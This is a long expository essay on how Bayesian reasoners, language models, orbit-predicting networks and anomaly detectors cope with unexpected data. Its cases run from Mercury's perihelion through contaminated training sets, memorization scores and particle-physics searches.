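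One could add the new theory when it turns up. Dennis Lindley took this view in a discussion among statisticians published in 1962, part of which is reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). He said that a Bayesian's conclusions always assume that nothing new will appear, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant hypothesis tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that Lindley would then be inconsistent. Bartlett had a point, because adding the new hypothesis means lowering the credence of the old ones without any new evidence against them.

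### Setting credence aside for unknown theories

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a reasoner should always keep some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true. When somebody formulates a new theory, the reasoner gives it some of the catch-all's credence, which John Earman later called "shaving off". Wenmackers and Romeijn turned the idea into a set of rules, which they illustrate with the example of a food inspector.

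An inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵ in a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless one. If she began undecided between the two, she should now be practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she considers a new possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and would turn positive on anything.

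She now gives the new hypothesis the credence it would have deserved before the tests, scales down her credences in the other two proportionally, and applies Bayes' theorem to the five results she already has. The last column of the table, which is not in Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, is for a case where only one batch of strips in a thousand is contaminated.

| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Credence with two hypotheses | With the third, all equal at the start | With the third starting at 1/1000 |
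|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000003 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000004 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | none | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

So the five old results can count heavily for a hypothesis she formed only after seeing them. They had seemed to show that the kitchen was careless, but they now count against it. The careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the clean one in every column, because the rules keep the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed.

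Every credence in the table assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The inspector cannot avoid this assumption, because nobody can say how probable five positive tests would be under a hypothesis that nobody has formulated. The physicist who kept 0.3 for the possibility that all her theories were wrong had the same difficulty calculating P(E). Wenmackers and Romeijn leave both the credence of the catch-all and its predictions as unknowns, which cancel when one compares two explicit theories. They accept that their reasoner can then say only which of the available theories the evidence favours and by how much, which is most of what one wants to know when comparing Einstein's theory with Newton's.

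Earman had worried that if the catch-all starts with a definite probability, each new theory takes some of it, until almost none remains for later theories. Leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified avoids this, but it also lets the inspector give a new hypothesis as much probability as she likes.

The inspector also has to choose a starting credence for the new hypothesis after she has seen the results, and Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that this resembles using counterfactual priors. They suggest using objective information where it exists, such as how often strips turn out to be contaminated. There were no such records for theories of gravity. But if the inspector skipped the starting credence and picked her present credence in contaminated strips directly, the five tests might not affect it.

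### Theories made to fit the data

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows mathematically why it can be dangerous to count old data as evidence for new theories. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and somebody has already proposed the correct hypothesis. A standard Bayesian who had considered that hypothesis from the start would eventually predict the tosses correctly. But suppose people keep proposing new hypotheses, each of which fits every toss so far and predicts that the next will be tails. After ten tosses with nine heads, the exact sequence has a probability of about 0.04 under the correct hypothesis and 1 under the new one. A new hypothesis with a starting credence of only 1 in 200 would then rise above 1 in 10. The next toss will probably refute it, but another will replace it, and the learner's predictions may never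 settle down.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the learner did, so that only later data can count in its favour. This restores the guarantee, but it would have given general relativity no credit in 1915 for explaining Mercury's orbit, which seems too harsh. The guarantee matters only if false hypotheses keep coming forever, since Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the learner finds the truth anyway if they eventually stop. A better rule would penalise only hypotheses made to fit the data.

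In work that began in the 1970s, the philosopher John Worrall argued that a known fact can fully support a theory as long as nobody used the fact to construct it. Philosophers call such a fact use-novel. Mercury's motion was not use-novel for Hall's law, since Hall had chosen his exponent to fit it, but it was use-novel for Einstein's theory, because Einstein put no figure for Mercury into his equations, even though he had long hoped to explain its motion. Worrall later allowed that if gravity does follow some exponent slightly above 2, Mercury's motion shows which one, but fitting the exponent this way gives no reason to believe that gravity follows such an exponent.

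It is not always clear what counts as using a fact. Zahavy lists the wrong result that Einstein's draft theory gave for Mercury among the problems that had built up against the theory by the summer of 1915. That result may therefore have helped Einstein decide to give up the draft theory but contributed nothing to the next one.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed a reason why it should matter how a theory was built. Someone who has all the data can always find a formula that fits them closely, but the formula will partly fit measurement error, which will be different in the next set of measurements. Statisticians call this overfitting. Suppose the true law is y = x, and four measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.2, 1.7, 3.3 and 3.8. The best straight line, y = 0.15 + 0.94x, misses some of them by about a third of a unit. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers,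 passes exactly through all four. At x = 5 the line predicts 4.85 and the cubic predicts 1.0, while the true value is 5.

Holding back the fourth measurement would have exposed the overfitting. The parabola that passes exactly through the first three points puts the fourth at 6.0, far from the measured 3.8, while the best line through those three puts it at about 4.2. A successful prediction is therefore good evidence that a theorist has not overfitted, but Hitchcock and Sober concluded that it is only indirect evidence. Anyone who can see the cubic can count its four adjustable numbers and distrust it without waiting for a fifth measurement. If we know that a theorist guarded against overfitting, it hardly matters whether the data came before the theory.

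This criterion suits general relativity well, because Einstein's formula for the perihelion had no adjustable parameters. It also suits a language model better than Worrall's rule does. A model that has read about Mercury's 43 arcseconds can hardly show that it proposed a theory without using that figure, but a critic can still count the theory's adjustable parameters.

### When a few labels go wrong

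The food inspector began to doubt her list because the results were improbable under everything on it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests experimentally whether a language model does something similar.

Li and colleagues used a task with sixteen positions in a row, each labeled 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every position from some point upward has label 1. Under an interval rule, only positions from one point to another have label 1. An interval from 4 to 14 gives the same labels as a threshold at 4 except at positions 15 and 16, where it gives 0. They also flipped 8 percent of the labels at random, so a learner that has assumed a threshold and then finds a 0 at position 15 could explain it in several ways. The label may be an error, 15 may be a permanent exception, the threshold may have moved, or the rule may be of another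 kind.

The task is small enough that Li and colleagues could calculate the ideal response exactly. They imposed a penalty for switching to the richer set of rules, to reflect the effort of looking for a new theory. In one of their cases, a threshold at 4 fits everything except two labels at position 15, and the learner has not seen a label for 16. An interval has a probability of 0.71, and a threshold with an exception at 15 has 0.21. With thirty predictions left and a moderate penalty, the learner should switch if the next query is position 2, where all the explanations agree, but wait for the answer if it is 16, where they disagree. With a higher penalty, it should record 15 as an exception and keep the threshold. A learner can therefore reasonably keep patching a theory even after it considers a new one more probable, which is a partial defence of Kuhn's normal scientists.

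To measure how strongly a model responds to the evidence for a new kind of rule, they wrote sequences in pairs. Both members of a pair fit every threshold rule equally well, or equally badly. In one, the odd labels sit together at the top, where a single interval explains them. In the other, they sit where no interval could. Li and colleagues then looked at the model's prediction for a position at the top that it had not seen. Their measure, κ, is

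κ = (model's shift in log-odds between the two sequences) / (ideal Bayesian's shift),

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds on the label the interval predicts. If the ideal reasoner gives that label a probability of 0.1 after one sequence and 0.9 after the other, its log-odds shift by 4.4. A model that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 shifts by 0.8, so its κ is 0.18. A reasoner that knew only about thresholds would score zero, since for it the two sequences are equally good evidence.

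All fourteen language models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had a κ between 0.09 and 0.43 after three odd positions. An ideal reasoner would score above 0.80 even if it started with a credence of only 0.005 in interval rules. The fourteen models are not fully independent, because they are versions of three models that the developers saved at successive stages of training.

A low score could mean that the models assigned interval rules a very low probability from the start. In that case κ would start low and climb as the odd labels accumulated, along a curve that Li and colleagues could calculate for each starting probability. They plotted 126 measured curves, one for each combination of model, way of writing out the sequence (three in all) and context (also three, in two of which eight example sequences came first). None followed a calculated curve.

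The models also changed their predictions in the wrong places. If the rule is an interval that ends at 14, the anomalous labels should change the prediction for 16 but not for 8, with a sharp step at the edge. The models' predictions showed no step and also shifted well inside the interval. Li and colleagues write that the models "respond to the failures and not to the rule that would explain them". A reasoner with no concept of an interval behaves much like this, because it can only suppose that the threshold has moved. The models did not match that reasoner exactly, since their κ was above zero.

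Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on the task itself did far better, so the task can be learned. The networks that had seen interval rules in training responded with the sharp step. When the researchers continued training without any interval sequences, the credence in intervals implied by the networks' behaviour fell from 0.25 to less than one in ten million. But the networks' internal activity still contained the relevant information, and a few hundred steps of the original training brought the behaviour back. A network can therefore keep most of what it needs to use a hypothesis even when that hypothesis has practically no influence on its predictions.

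These results are weak evidence about the largest current models, because the models tested were small and Li and colleagues read most answers directly from next-word probabilities, without letting the model reason first. The task also resembles science only loosely, because a language model has surely encountered the idea of an interval before, though this makes its failure to use the idea here more striking.

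### Orbits without a law of gravitation

A network trained on planetary orbits has no explicit list of hypotheses, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where planets would be next. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

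Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small share of the true values. Those should have been enough for a network that had learned Newton's law, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for short formulas looked for the law that best described the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and left out distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

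The training data gave the network no strong reason to learn Newton's law, though. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet in the data followed a perfect ellipse. Johannes Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description always held in the simulation, which included no anomaly like Mercury's orbit.

Later work supports this reading. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. When the network was given a hundred past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions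 of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone, but under Newton's law they are enough to calculate the next position.

The network that saw a hundred positions also made better long-range predictions, so optimizing for accuracy favored a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. The researchers got the Newtonian model by giving the network less information. They already knew what they hoped to find, unlike anyone looking for an unknown law.

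In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) had language models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In some of these worlds, for example, attraction periodically turns into repulsion or invisible bodies pull on the visible ones. A model could run up to sixteen rounds of experiments by placing test particles and watching them move. It then had to submit both a program that predicted new trajectories and a written explanation, which another language model graded against an expert's notes. The model being tested passed only if it did well on both the predictions and the explanation.

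Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed most often. It solved 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 22 percent on a single attempt and 36 percent at least once in five, although its predictions were more accurate than Claude's. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after the fourth round of experiments, but its explanations did not. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, which is roughly what Newcomb did with Mercury.

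Neither of these two models ever proposed that invisible bodies existed in the world that contained ten of them. Claude instead assigned the visible bodies a stronger pull than they had. Le Verrier might have done better here, because he looked for unseen mass whenever an orbit didn't match predictions. In another world, there were three kinds of particles that pulled with different strengths, but the two models treated all the particles as alike in all ten of their attempts. In one of these attempts, Claude noticed an asymmetry in the data and worked out a formula for it, but then dismissed it.

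Wiemann and colleagues had Claude sort the two models' failures by cause, so the details need some caution. Failing to consider the right kind of law was the main cause in 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures and 6 of Claude's 30. Many of the rest had more ordinary causes, such as badly chosen experiments and programs that broke down when two particles came close together. Both models ran at their default settings, and newer models may well do better.

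### Whether Newton's errors were too small to learn from

Zahavy cites the orbit network to support his argument that Newton's theory left a learner almost no error to reduce. Training reduces a network's error by adjusting its parameters according to the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each parameter. Without an error, there is no gradient to move the network towards a new theory.

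Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, so a program that scored predictions as a fraction of that distance would hardly register an error of 43 arcseconds. But Einstein gave the excess as 45 ± 5, which is nine times its uncertainty. The measurement's surprisal is about 58 bits higher under plain Newtonian theory than under general relativity (equivalent to the factor of more than 10¹⁷), which is a large error signal for a single number.

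However, the signal does not point towards relativity. By the measure used for Hutter's prior, writing 43 into Newton's theory by hand adds only six or seven bits. A learner that tried only to shorten its description of the data would make that change, and would then gain little from a new theory of space and time. Zahavy similarly says that such a system might prefer to patch Newton's theory with something like Vulcan, because curved geometry makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. This argument is better than the one about near-zero error, but by 1911 the Moon's motion and the eclipse photographs had ruled out the simplest patches.

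The size of Newton's error makes no difference to a language model's training, because training scores the model on predicting words rather than orbits. Zahavy's conclusion that training would not push such a model towards relativity is therefore probably correct, but it would be just as correct if Newton's theory had been wildly wrong and astronomers had kept defending it.

A model could still recognize support for a theory that somebody else supplies. It could derive what the new theory implies and compare that with what the old one allows, all within its answer and without a gradient update. Similarly, once somebody suggests to the inspector that the strips are contaminated, the inspector can compare the two explanations with arithmetic.

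Vafa's network and the models in DiscoverPhysics had to find the law themselves, so their failures don't show whether they would have accepted it from someone else. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that. In one version of their experiment, they described all four kinds of sequence to the models, including the interval rules, and said how common each kind was. The models could then choose whether to switch to the richer set of rules. Most models became more likely to switch, but they were no more likely to do so when the sequence followed an interval than when it followed a threshold.

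The difficulty seems to have been working out how much the new rules would improve predictions. When Li and colleagues told the models this, the models were more willing to switch when the improvement was larger. Three models that could reason at length before answering also weighed the improvement sensibly against what they had to give up to switch. Only one of those three, Qwen 3 8B, finished reasoning within the limit when it had to estimate the improvement from the sequence alone. Its probability of switching was at most 0.06 higher for an interval sequence than for the matching threshold sequence.

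## Anomaly detectors trained on data that contain the anomalies

A learner with no rival theory could still detect that some of its data are unlike the rest. Engineers build programs called anomaly detectors to do this, for instance to find fraudulent payments, defective parts or intruders on a computer network. Nobody can list every kind of fraud in advance, so engineers usually train a detector on normal examples and have it flag whatever looks different. In this field, an anomaly is a data point that differs from most others, whether or not any theory rules it out.

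Engineers who build anomaly detectors have a problem similar to the one with Mercury. Their training data often contain some of the anomalies they want to find, such as frauds that nobody caught. They call this contamination, and a detector trained on such data may learn that fraud is normal.

### How a detector absorbs an anomaly

Some detectors estimate a probability density, a curve that is high where data are common and low where they are rare. A new point's anomaly score is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the density at that point. The method assumes that normal data cluster in a few regions and that anomalies lie outside them.

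Another kind, the autoencoder, is a neural network trained to compress each example into a few numbers and then rebuild the example from them. Those numbers can't store every detail, so the network relies on regularities in its training data. A network trained only on images of intact bottles will rebuild an image of a cracked one badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe contaminated data as a mixture:

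training density = (1 − ε) × density of normal data + ε × density of anomalies,

where ε is the anomalies' share. Researchers usually test values of ε up to 20 percent. In a standard collection of 57 datasets, the median share of anomalies is 5 percent.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 numbers in a training set come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10 are anomalies close to 6. The table gives surprisals in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

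| Model | Surprisal of a point at 6 | Surprisal of an ordinary point at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve fitted to clean data | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| One normal curve fitted to all 1,000 points | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Flexible model with a second, narrow curve at 6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

A single curve fitted to all the data widens only slightly because of the ten anomalies, to a standard deviation of 1.16, and a point at 6 still gets by far the highest anomaly score. The flexible model can add a second curve around the anomalies, with a weight of 0.01 and a spread of 0.1. A point at 6 then scores as less anomalous than an ordinary point at 2.5, and about 32 of the 990 ordinary points score as more anomalous than the anomalies.

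The flexible model fails as a detector because it describes the data best, anomalies included. Newcomb's planetary tables had the same defect, since the constant he added made them more accurate but hid Mercury's deviation from Newtonian theory. A language model is also very flexible, so a sentence about the 43 arcseconds that appears often in its training data is about as unsurprising under that model as a point at 6 is under the third model.

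Autoencoders with enough capacity fail in a similar way because they learn to reconstruct the anomalies too. Newer detectors that train a network to output values near zero at every training point have the same problem. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that this training teaches the network to treat the anomalies as normal.

### Guessing which examples are anomalous

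If engineers knew which ten points were anomalies, they could remove them. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for guessing which points are anomalies during training. The method uses two losses, one that is low for points that look normal and another that is low for points that look anomalous. At each step, it ranks the examples by the difference between the two losses and labels the top few percent as anomalous. It then adjusts the network to lower the first loss on the examples labelled normal and the second loss on the rest, and ranks the examples again with the adjusted network. The suspected anomalies stay in the training set and help the network learn what normal data do not look like.

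Qiu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They treated one kind as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and let anomalies make up 10 percent of the training set. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal example. Guessing scores 50 percent. One strong detector scored 95.7 percent after training on clean data and 91.3 after training on the contaminated data. Removing suspected anomalies raised the contaminated score to 93.5, and the new method raised it to 94.9. On photographs of clothing, contamination lowered the score further, from 94.7 to 85.0, and the new method raised it to 92.9.

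The user has to specify what share of the data is anomalous. A wrong guess does little harm, at least on CIFAR-10, where an error of five percentage points lowered the score by at most 1.4. Bad starting labels are a bigger danger. In the example with 1,000 numbers, a program that began with the single curve would correctly label the ten points near 6 as anomalous. If it began with the flexible model, it would pick the ten most extreme ordinary points, those beyond about 2.6, and train the detector to reject them. Something like this may have happened with surveillance video in which about 30 percent of the training frames were anomalous. The program scored 56.8, while a detector that made no adjustment for the contamination scored 66.6. A more cautious version of the program, which treated each suspected anomaly as half normal and half anomalous, scored 71.5.

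Later methods try to stabilize the guesses about which examples are anomalies. If a network's own scores determine which examples to leave out of training, an example that scores as slightly anomalous at one step can score as more anomalous at the next, because the network is no longer trained on it. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching* avoids this loop by using a second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, to select the examples to leave out. Across the 57 datasets, the full method had the best results of the 14 methods compared on two standard measures. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains several models on different subsets of the data. Their outputs tend to be similar for common patterns and to differ for rare anomalies, so these differences are used to identify which examples to remove.

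Patra and Ben Taieb deal with a detector that has already absorbed the anomalies and that nobody can retrain, perhaps because a company bought it. They multiply its density at each point x by

exp(T(x) / β),

where T(x) is a judgement from some other source of how normal the point is, and a smaller β gives that judgement more weight. If the other source made a value of 6 a thousand times less credible relative to ordinary values, the flexible model's surprisal there would rise from 3.2 to 10.1.

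For images, the judgement came from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which compared each image with written descriptions of normal and defective objects. On one set of industrial products, a contaminated detector had an AUC of only 27 percent, much worse than guessing. The correction raised it to 63, but CLIP alone scored 74. On another industrial set, the correction lowered a detector's score from 89 percent to 69, because CLIP was much weaker there. A version that sets β automatically reduced some of these losses, but not all. The correction works when the other source is more accurate than the detector. An astronomer in 1900 would have had trouble finding an independent judgement of Newton's theory, because almost everyone qualified to give one had learned from the same books.

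### What a network learns first

A network usually learns the common patterns in its data before the rare ones, so an anomaly may have a high loss early in training even if the network later learns it completely. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, a simple autoencoder goes through a period of training when every normal example has a lower loss than any anomaly far enough from the normal data. This period is longer when normal examples form tight groups of similar size and anomalies are few.

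A test of the theorem used 2,000 simulated points in a plane, most of them in three groups. When 3 percent of the points were anomalies, the network's losses separated them from normal points with an AUC of at least 90 percent for 391 passes through the data, compared with only 94 passes when 25 percent were anomalies.

Results on real data are more modest. Kim and Kim used their theory to improve an existing method, raising its average AUC over 57 datasets from 75.7 to 76.6 percent. The improved method outperformed all 22 older methods they compared it with, but it still ranks an anomaly below a normal example almost a quarter of the time.

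*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find anomalies in training data using only the first ten rounds of an autoencoder's training. After each round, the method measures how closely the autoencoder's reconstruction of each example matches the original. The match should change fairly steadily for normal examples and jump around for anomalies. The method removes the examples whose changes look unusual and trains an ordinary detector on the rest. This improved the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, by 11.2 percent on average, and usually kept at least 90 percent of the normal examples.

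The method also flags some examples as anomalies even when the data contain none, and it works badly when contamination is heavy. Masakuna and colleagues assume that anomalies in the training set are harmful noise, although they acknowledge that rare cases may occasionally carry useful information. Their assumption is reasonable for network security, but in science the method could delete the most valuable observations. An investigator looking for evidence against a theory would want to see which examples were deleted.

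The early loss would probably not pick out Mercury from the astronomy of 1911. It is high for examples that are rare and unlike the others, but astronomers had been writing about Mercury's perihelion for fifty years, so a model trained on their texts might learn the figure fairly early. Kim and Kim note that a network may also make the opposite mistake and treat a small but normal group as outliers.

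### Training with and without an example

A more direct way to find out what a model has absorbed is to train it again without the example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define an example's memorization score as

(chance of predicting its label correctly after training with it) − (chance of predicting its label correctly after training without it).

A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because a network trained on other cat photographs can recognize it. A cat photograph mislabelled as a dog may score near 1, because no other photograph would lead a network to label it a dog.

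The second term has the form of a counterfactual prior. It is the probability that a learner would give the example after seeing much the same data without it. Bayesians wanted to know this probability for Einstein and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Suppose models trained with a fact give it a probability of 0.99 and models trained without it give it 0.01, for a score of 0.98. If we treat the models' probabilities as credences, the fact could make a theory that implies it at most 1.01 times as probable under the first probability, but up to 100 times as probable under the second.

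Feldman and Zhang also define the influence of example x on example z as how well the network predicts z after training with x, minus how well it predicts z after training without x. This closely matches Skyrms's proposal for measuring how much a fact supports a theory. If z were a question about whether Newton's law was exact, the influence of the reports about Mercury would measure how much they had changed the model's answer. That influence might be close to zero even if the reports had high memorization scores, because a model can learn a fact along with an explanation that reconciles it with the law.

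Van Fraassen objected that nobody can say what physicists would have believed in a history without the anomaly. With a neural network, developers can find out by training it again without the anomaly. Retraining once for every example would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so they could use the same 2,000 networks for every photograph. *TRAP* (2026) reduces the number to two by training one model on each half of the data. This gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate is noisy.

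About 32 percent of the ImageNet photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Leaving them out of training lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for leaving out the same number at random. Memorizing unusual examples therefore helps a network recognize other unusual examples. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test photographs that depended strongly on particular memorized photographs, and 1,298 of them depended on just one.

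A high score does not show why an example was hard to predict. Feldman and Zhang found that the photographs with high scores included both unusual but correctly labelled pictures and mistakes. *APEX* (2026) reviews later work that separates the two by how a network learns them. That work warns against drawing conclusions from the score without first separating them. A correct report of Mercury's excess and a report with a misprinted figure could have equally high scores.

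### Facts that appear many times

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 small language models on random quarters of the documents and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next word or part of a word. A press release written in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that had not seen one of them had seen many others like it. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

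*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 100 models and images of digits. The ten most memorized examples of a rare digit each appeared exactly once in the training set.

A fact that many writers repeat therefore gets a low score even if the model knows it very well. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 1,000 copies of a language model, each trained further on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most questions appeared once, but 100 appeared in five versions that differed by a single word or part of a word. Including a record in the training data lowered the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41 for unique records but only 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies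 much more accurately, with an average similarity to the original of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

The ten points near 6 show why. If one of them is left out, the flexible model still trains on the other nine, and its surprisal at 6 rises only from 3.2 to 3.3. If all ten are left out, it rises to 18.9. Only about one random half in a thousand would leave out all ten. Even Zhang and colleagues' random quarters would practically never leave out every report of a fact that appears in a hundred documents.

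Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how much each training example influences a given one. The most influential example, normally the record itself, had about nine times as much influence as the next when the record was unique, but 1.3 times as much when it had near-copies. An investigator could use a low ratio to find the other members of the group and then train a model without any of them. For Mercury, the training data would still include texts that merely depend on the excess, such as Newcomb's tables.

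### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the training that has already taken place. One version, called TracIn, uses the gradient of the network's loss on each example, a list with one number for each parameter. It adds up, over the training steps that used example x,

step size × (gradient of the loss on z · gradient of the loss on x),

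where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. (When a step uses several examples at once, one divides by their number.) The product is positive when the adjustment that helps with x also helps with z. Setting z equal to x gives the self-influence, a cheap stand-in for the memorization score.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the network has to adjust to fit them, while the rest of the data already support the ordinary examples. Self-influence works well for finding simple errors. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli changed 20 percent of the labels for one class of handwritten digits and used self-influence to find nearly 90 percent of the changed examples.

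Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared four ways of using influence to find bad training data. Self-influence was best at finding randomly mislabelled examples, but no method reliably found anomalies. In one test, they added a group of clothing pictures to a set of handwritten digits and labelled them all as the same digit. The network learned to classify the group perfectly, and all four methods failed to separate it from the normal data, because training on each clothing picture helped the network fit the others, as with the ten points near 6.

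In another test, the anomalies were members of a class that Myrtakis and colleagues had made rare. Self-influence summed over all of training missed nearly all of them in two datasets. Self-influence from only the first pass through the data found every one in the first dataset and did considerably better in the second. The anomalies had affected the network early in training, but the sum hid this. Developers who want to know how an anomalous fact affected a language model may therefore learn more from versions saved early in training than from the finished model.

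### Comparing two contaminated samples

Particle physicists have a method that does not require clean data. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), protons collide and often produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. If some collisions created an unknown heavy particle that decayed into two jets, the combined mass of the jets would tend to lie near the particle's mass. These collisions would be the signal and all others the background, but nobody can tell for certain which kind a single collision is.

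Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved that physicists can train a program to separate signal from background using two unlabelled samples that both contain signal, as long as the proportions differ. Let f₁ and f₂ be the signal's share of each sample, and let R be how many times more probable a collision's features are for signal than for background. Then the features are

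(f₁R + 1 − f₁) / (f₂R + 1 − f₂)

times as probable in the first sample as in the second. As *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) also explains, this ratio rises with R whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. A program that ranks collisions by how much they look like the first sample therefore ranks them by how much they look like signal, and it doesn't need to know either share.

Suppose a second set of 1,000 numbers has only 2 points near 6 instead of 10. Values near 6 are five times as common in the first set as in the second, while ordinary values are about 0.99 times as common. Comparing the two sets reveals the anomalies, even though a flexible model of either set would have fit them along with the ordinary values.

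In practice, physicists pick a range of combined masses as the signal region and compare it with the masses on either side. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) describes three such methods. They all need the background to look the same in both samples, since a program would otherwise learn to recognize differences in the background. But jets change gradually with mass. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), a search at the LHC's ATLAS detector, used the neighbouring masses to correct for this. One of its methods adjusted simulated collisions, and another adjusted real ones.

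With unlimited data, such a program would be as good as one trained on labelled signal (*Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables*, 2025). With limited data, it needs enough signal to learn from. In the LHC Olympics, a 2020 competition, teams searched for particles hidden in simulated collisions. One test set had fewer than a thousand signal collisions among a million, and another had none. A common benchmark based on the competition's practice data has about 770 signal collisions among 121,000 others in the signal region, or 0.6 percent. The background count has a standard deviation of about √121,000, or 348, so the signal adds only 2.2 standard deviations to the total count, less than the five that physicists normally require to announce a discovery.

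Suppose a program learns to keep half of the signal and 1 percent of the background. That leaves 385 signal collisions and 1,210 background collisions, an excess of 11 standard deviations. To reach five standard deviations, the same program would need about 350 signal collisions before the selection, or 0.3 percent of the data. With 77 it would reach only 1.1, and it would actually do worse, because 77 examples among 121,000 are probably too few to learn from. How strong a signal must be for a search to find it therefore depends on how distinctive the signal is, but if it adds much less than one standard deviation before the selection, there may be nothing for the program to find.

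Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, report that searches with these newer methods have not yet found a new particle. They also cite a proof that no statistical test can be sensitive to every departure from what physicists expect, so even a search that assumes very little about the signal will miss some kinds of signal.

### Rare data and unexpected data

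Amram and colleagues distinguish an outlier, a single data point that is unusual by itself, from a collective anomaly, in which every point looks ordinary but there are too many of one kind. Mercury's anomaly is closer to the second, because no single observation of the planet looked strange.

Physicists sometimes use an anomaly detector to compare many observations with a theory. They simulate particle collisions under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, and train a program to tell the simulated collisions from real ones. An astronomer could have simulated Mercury's orbit under Newton's law with all the known planets, and trained a program to tell the simulated orbit from the observed one. If the astronomer had used Newcomb's tables for the simulation, the program would have found almost no difference, because Newcomb had already added the missing 43 arcseconds.

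A detector trained on Mercury's recorded motion, with no theory to compare it against, would treat the anomaly as normal. It would learn that the perihelion moves by about 575 arcseconds a century, as it did in every century on record. Given an orbit whose perihelion moved by 532 arcseconds a century, as Newton's theory predicted, it would flag that orbit as the anomaly.

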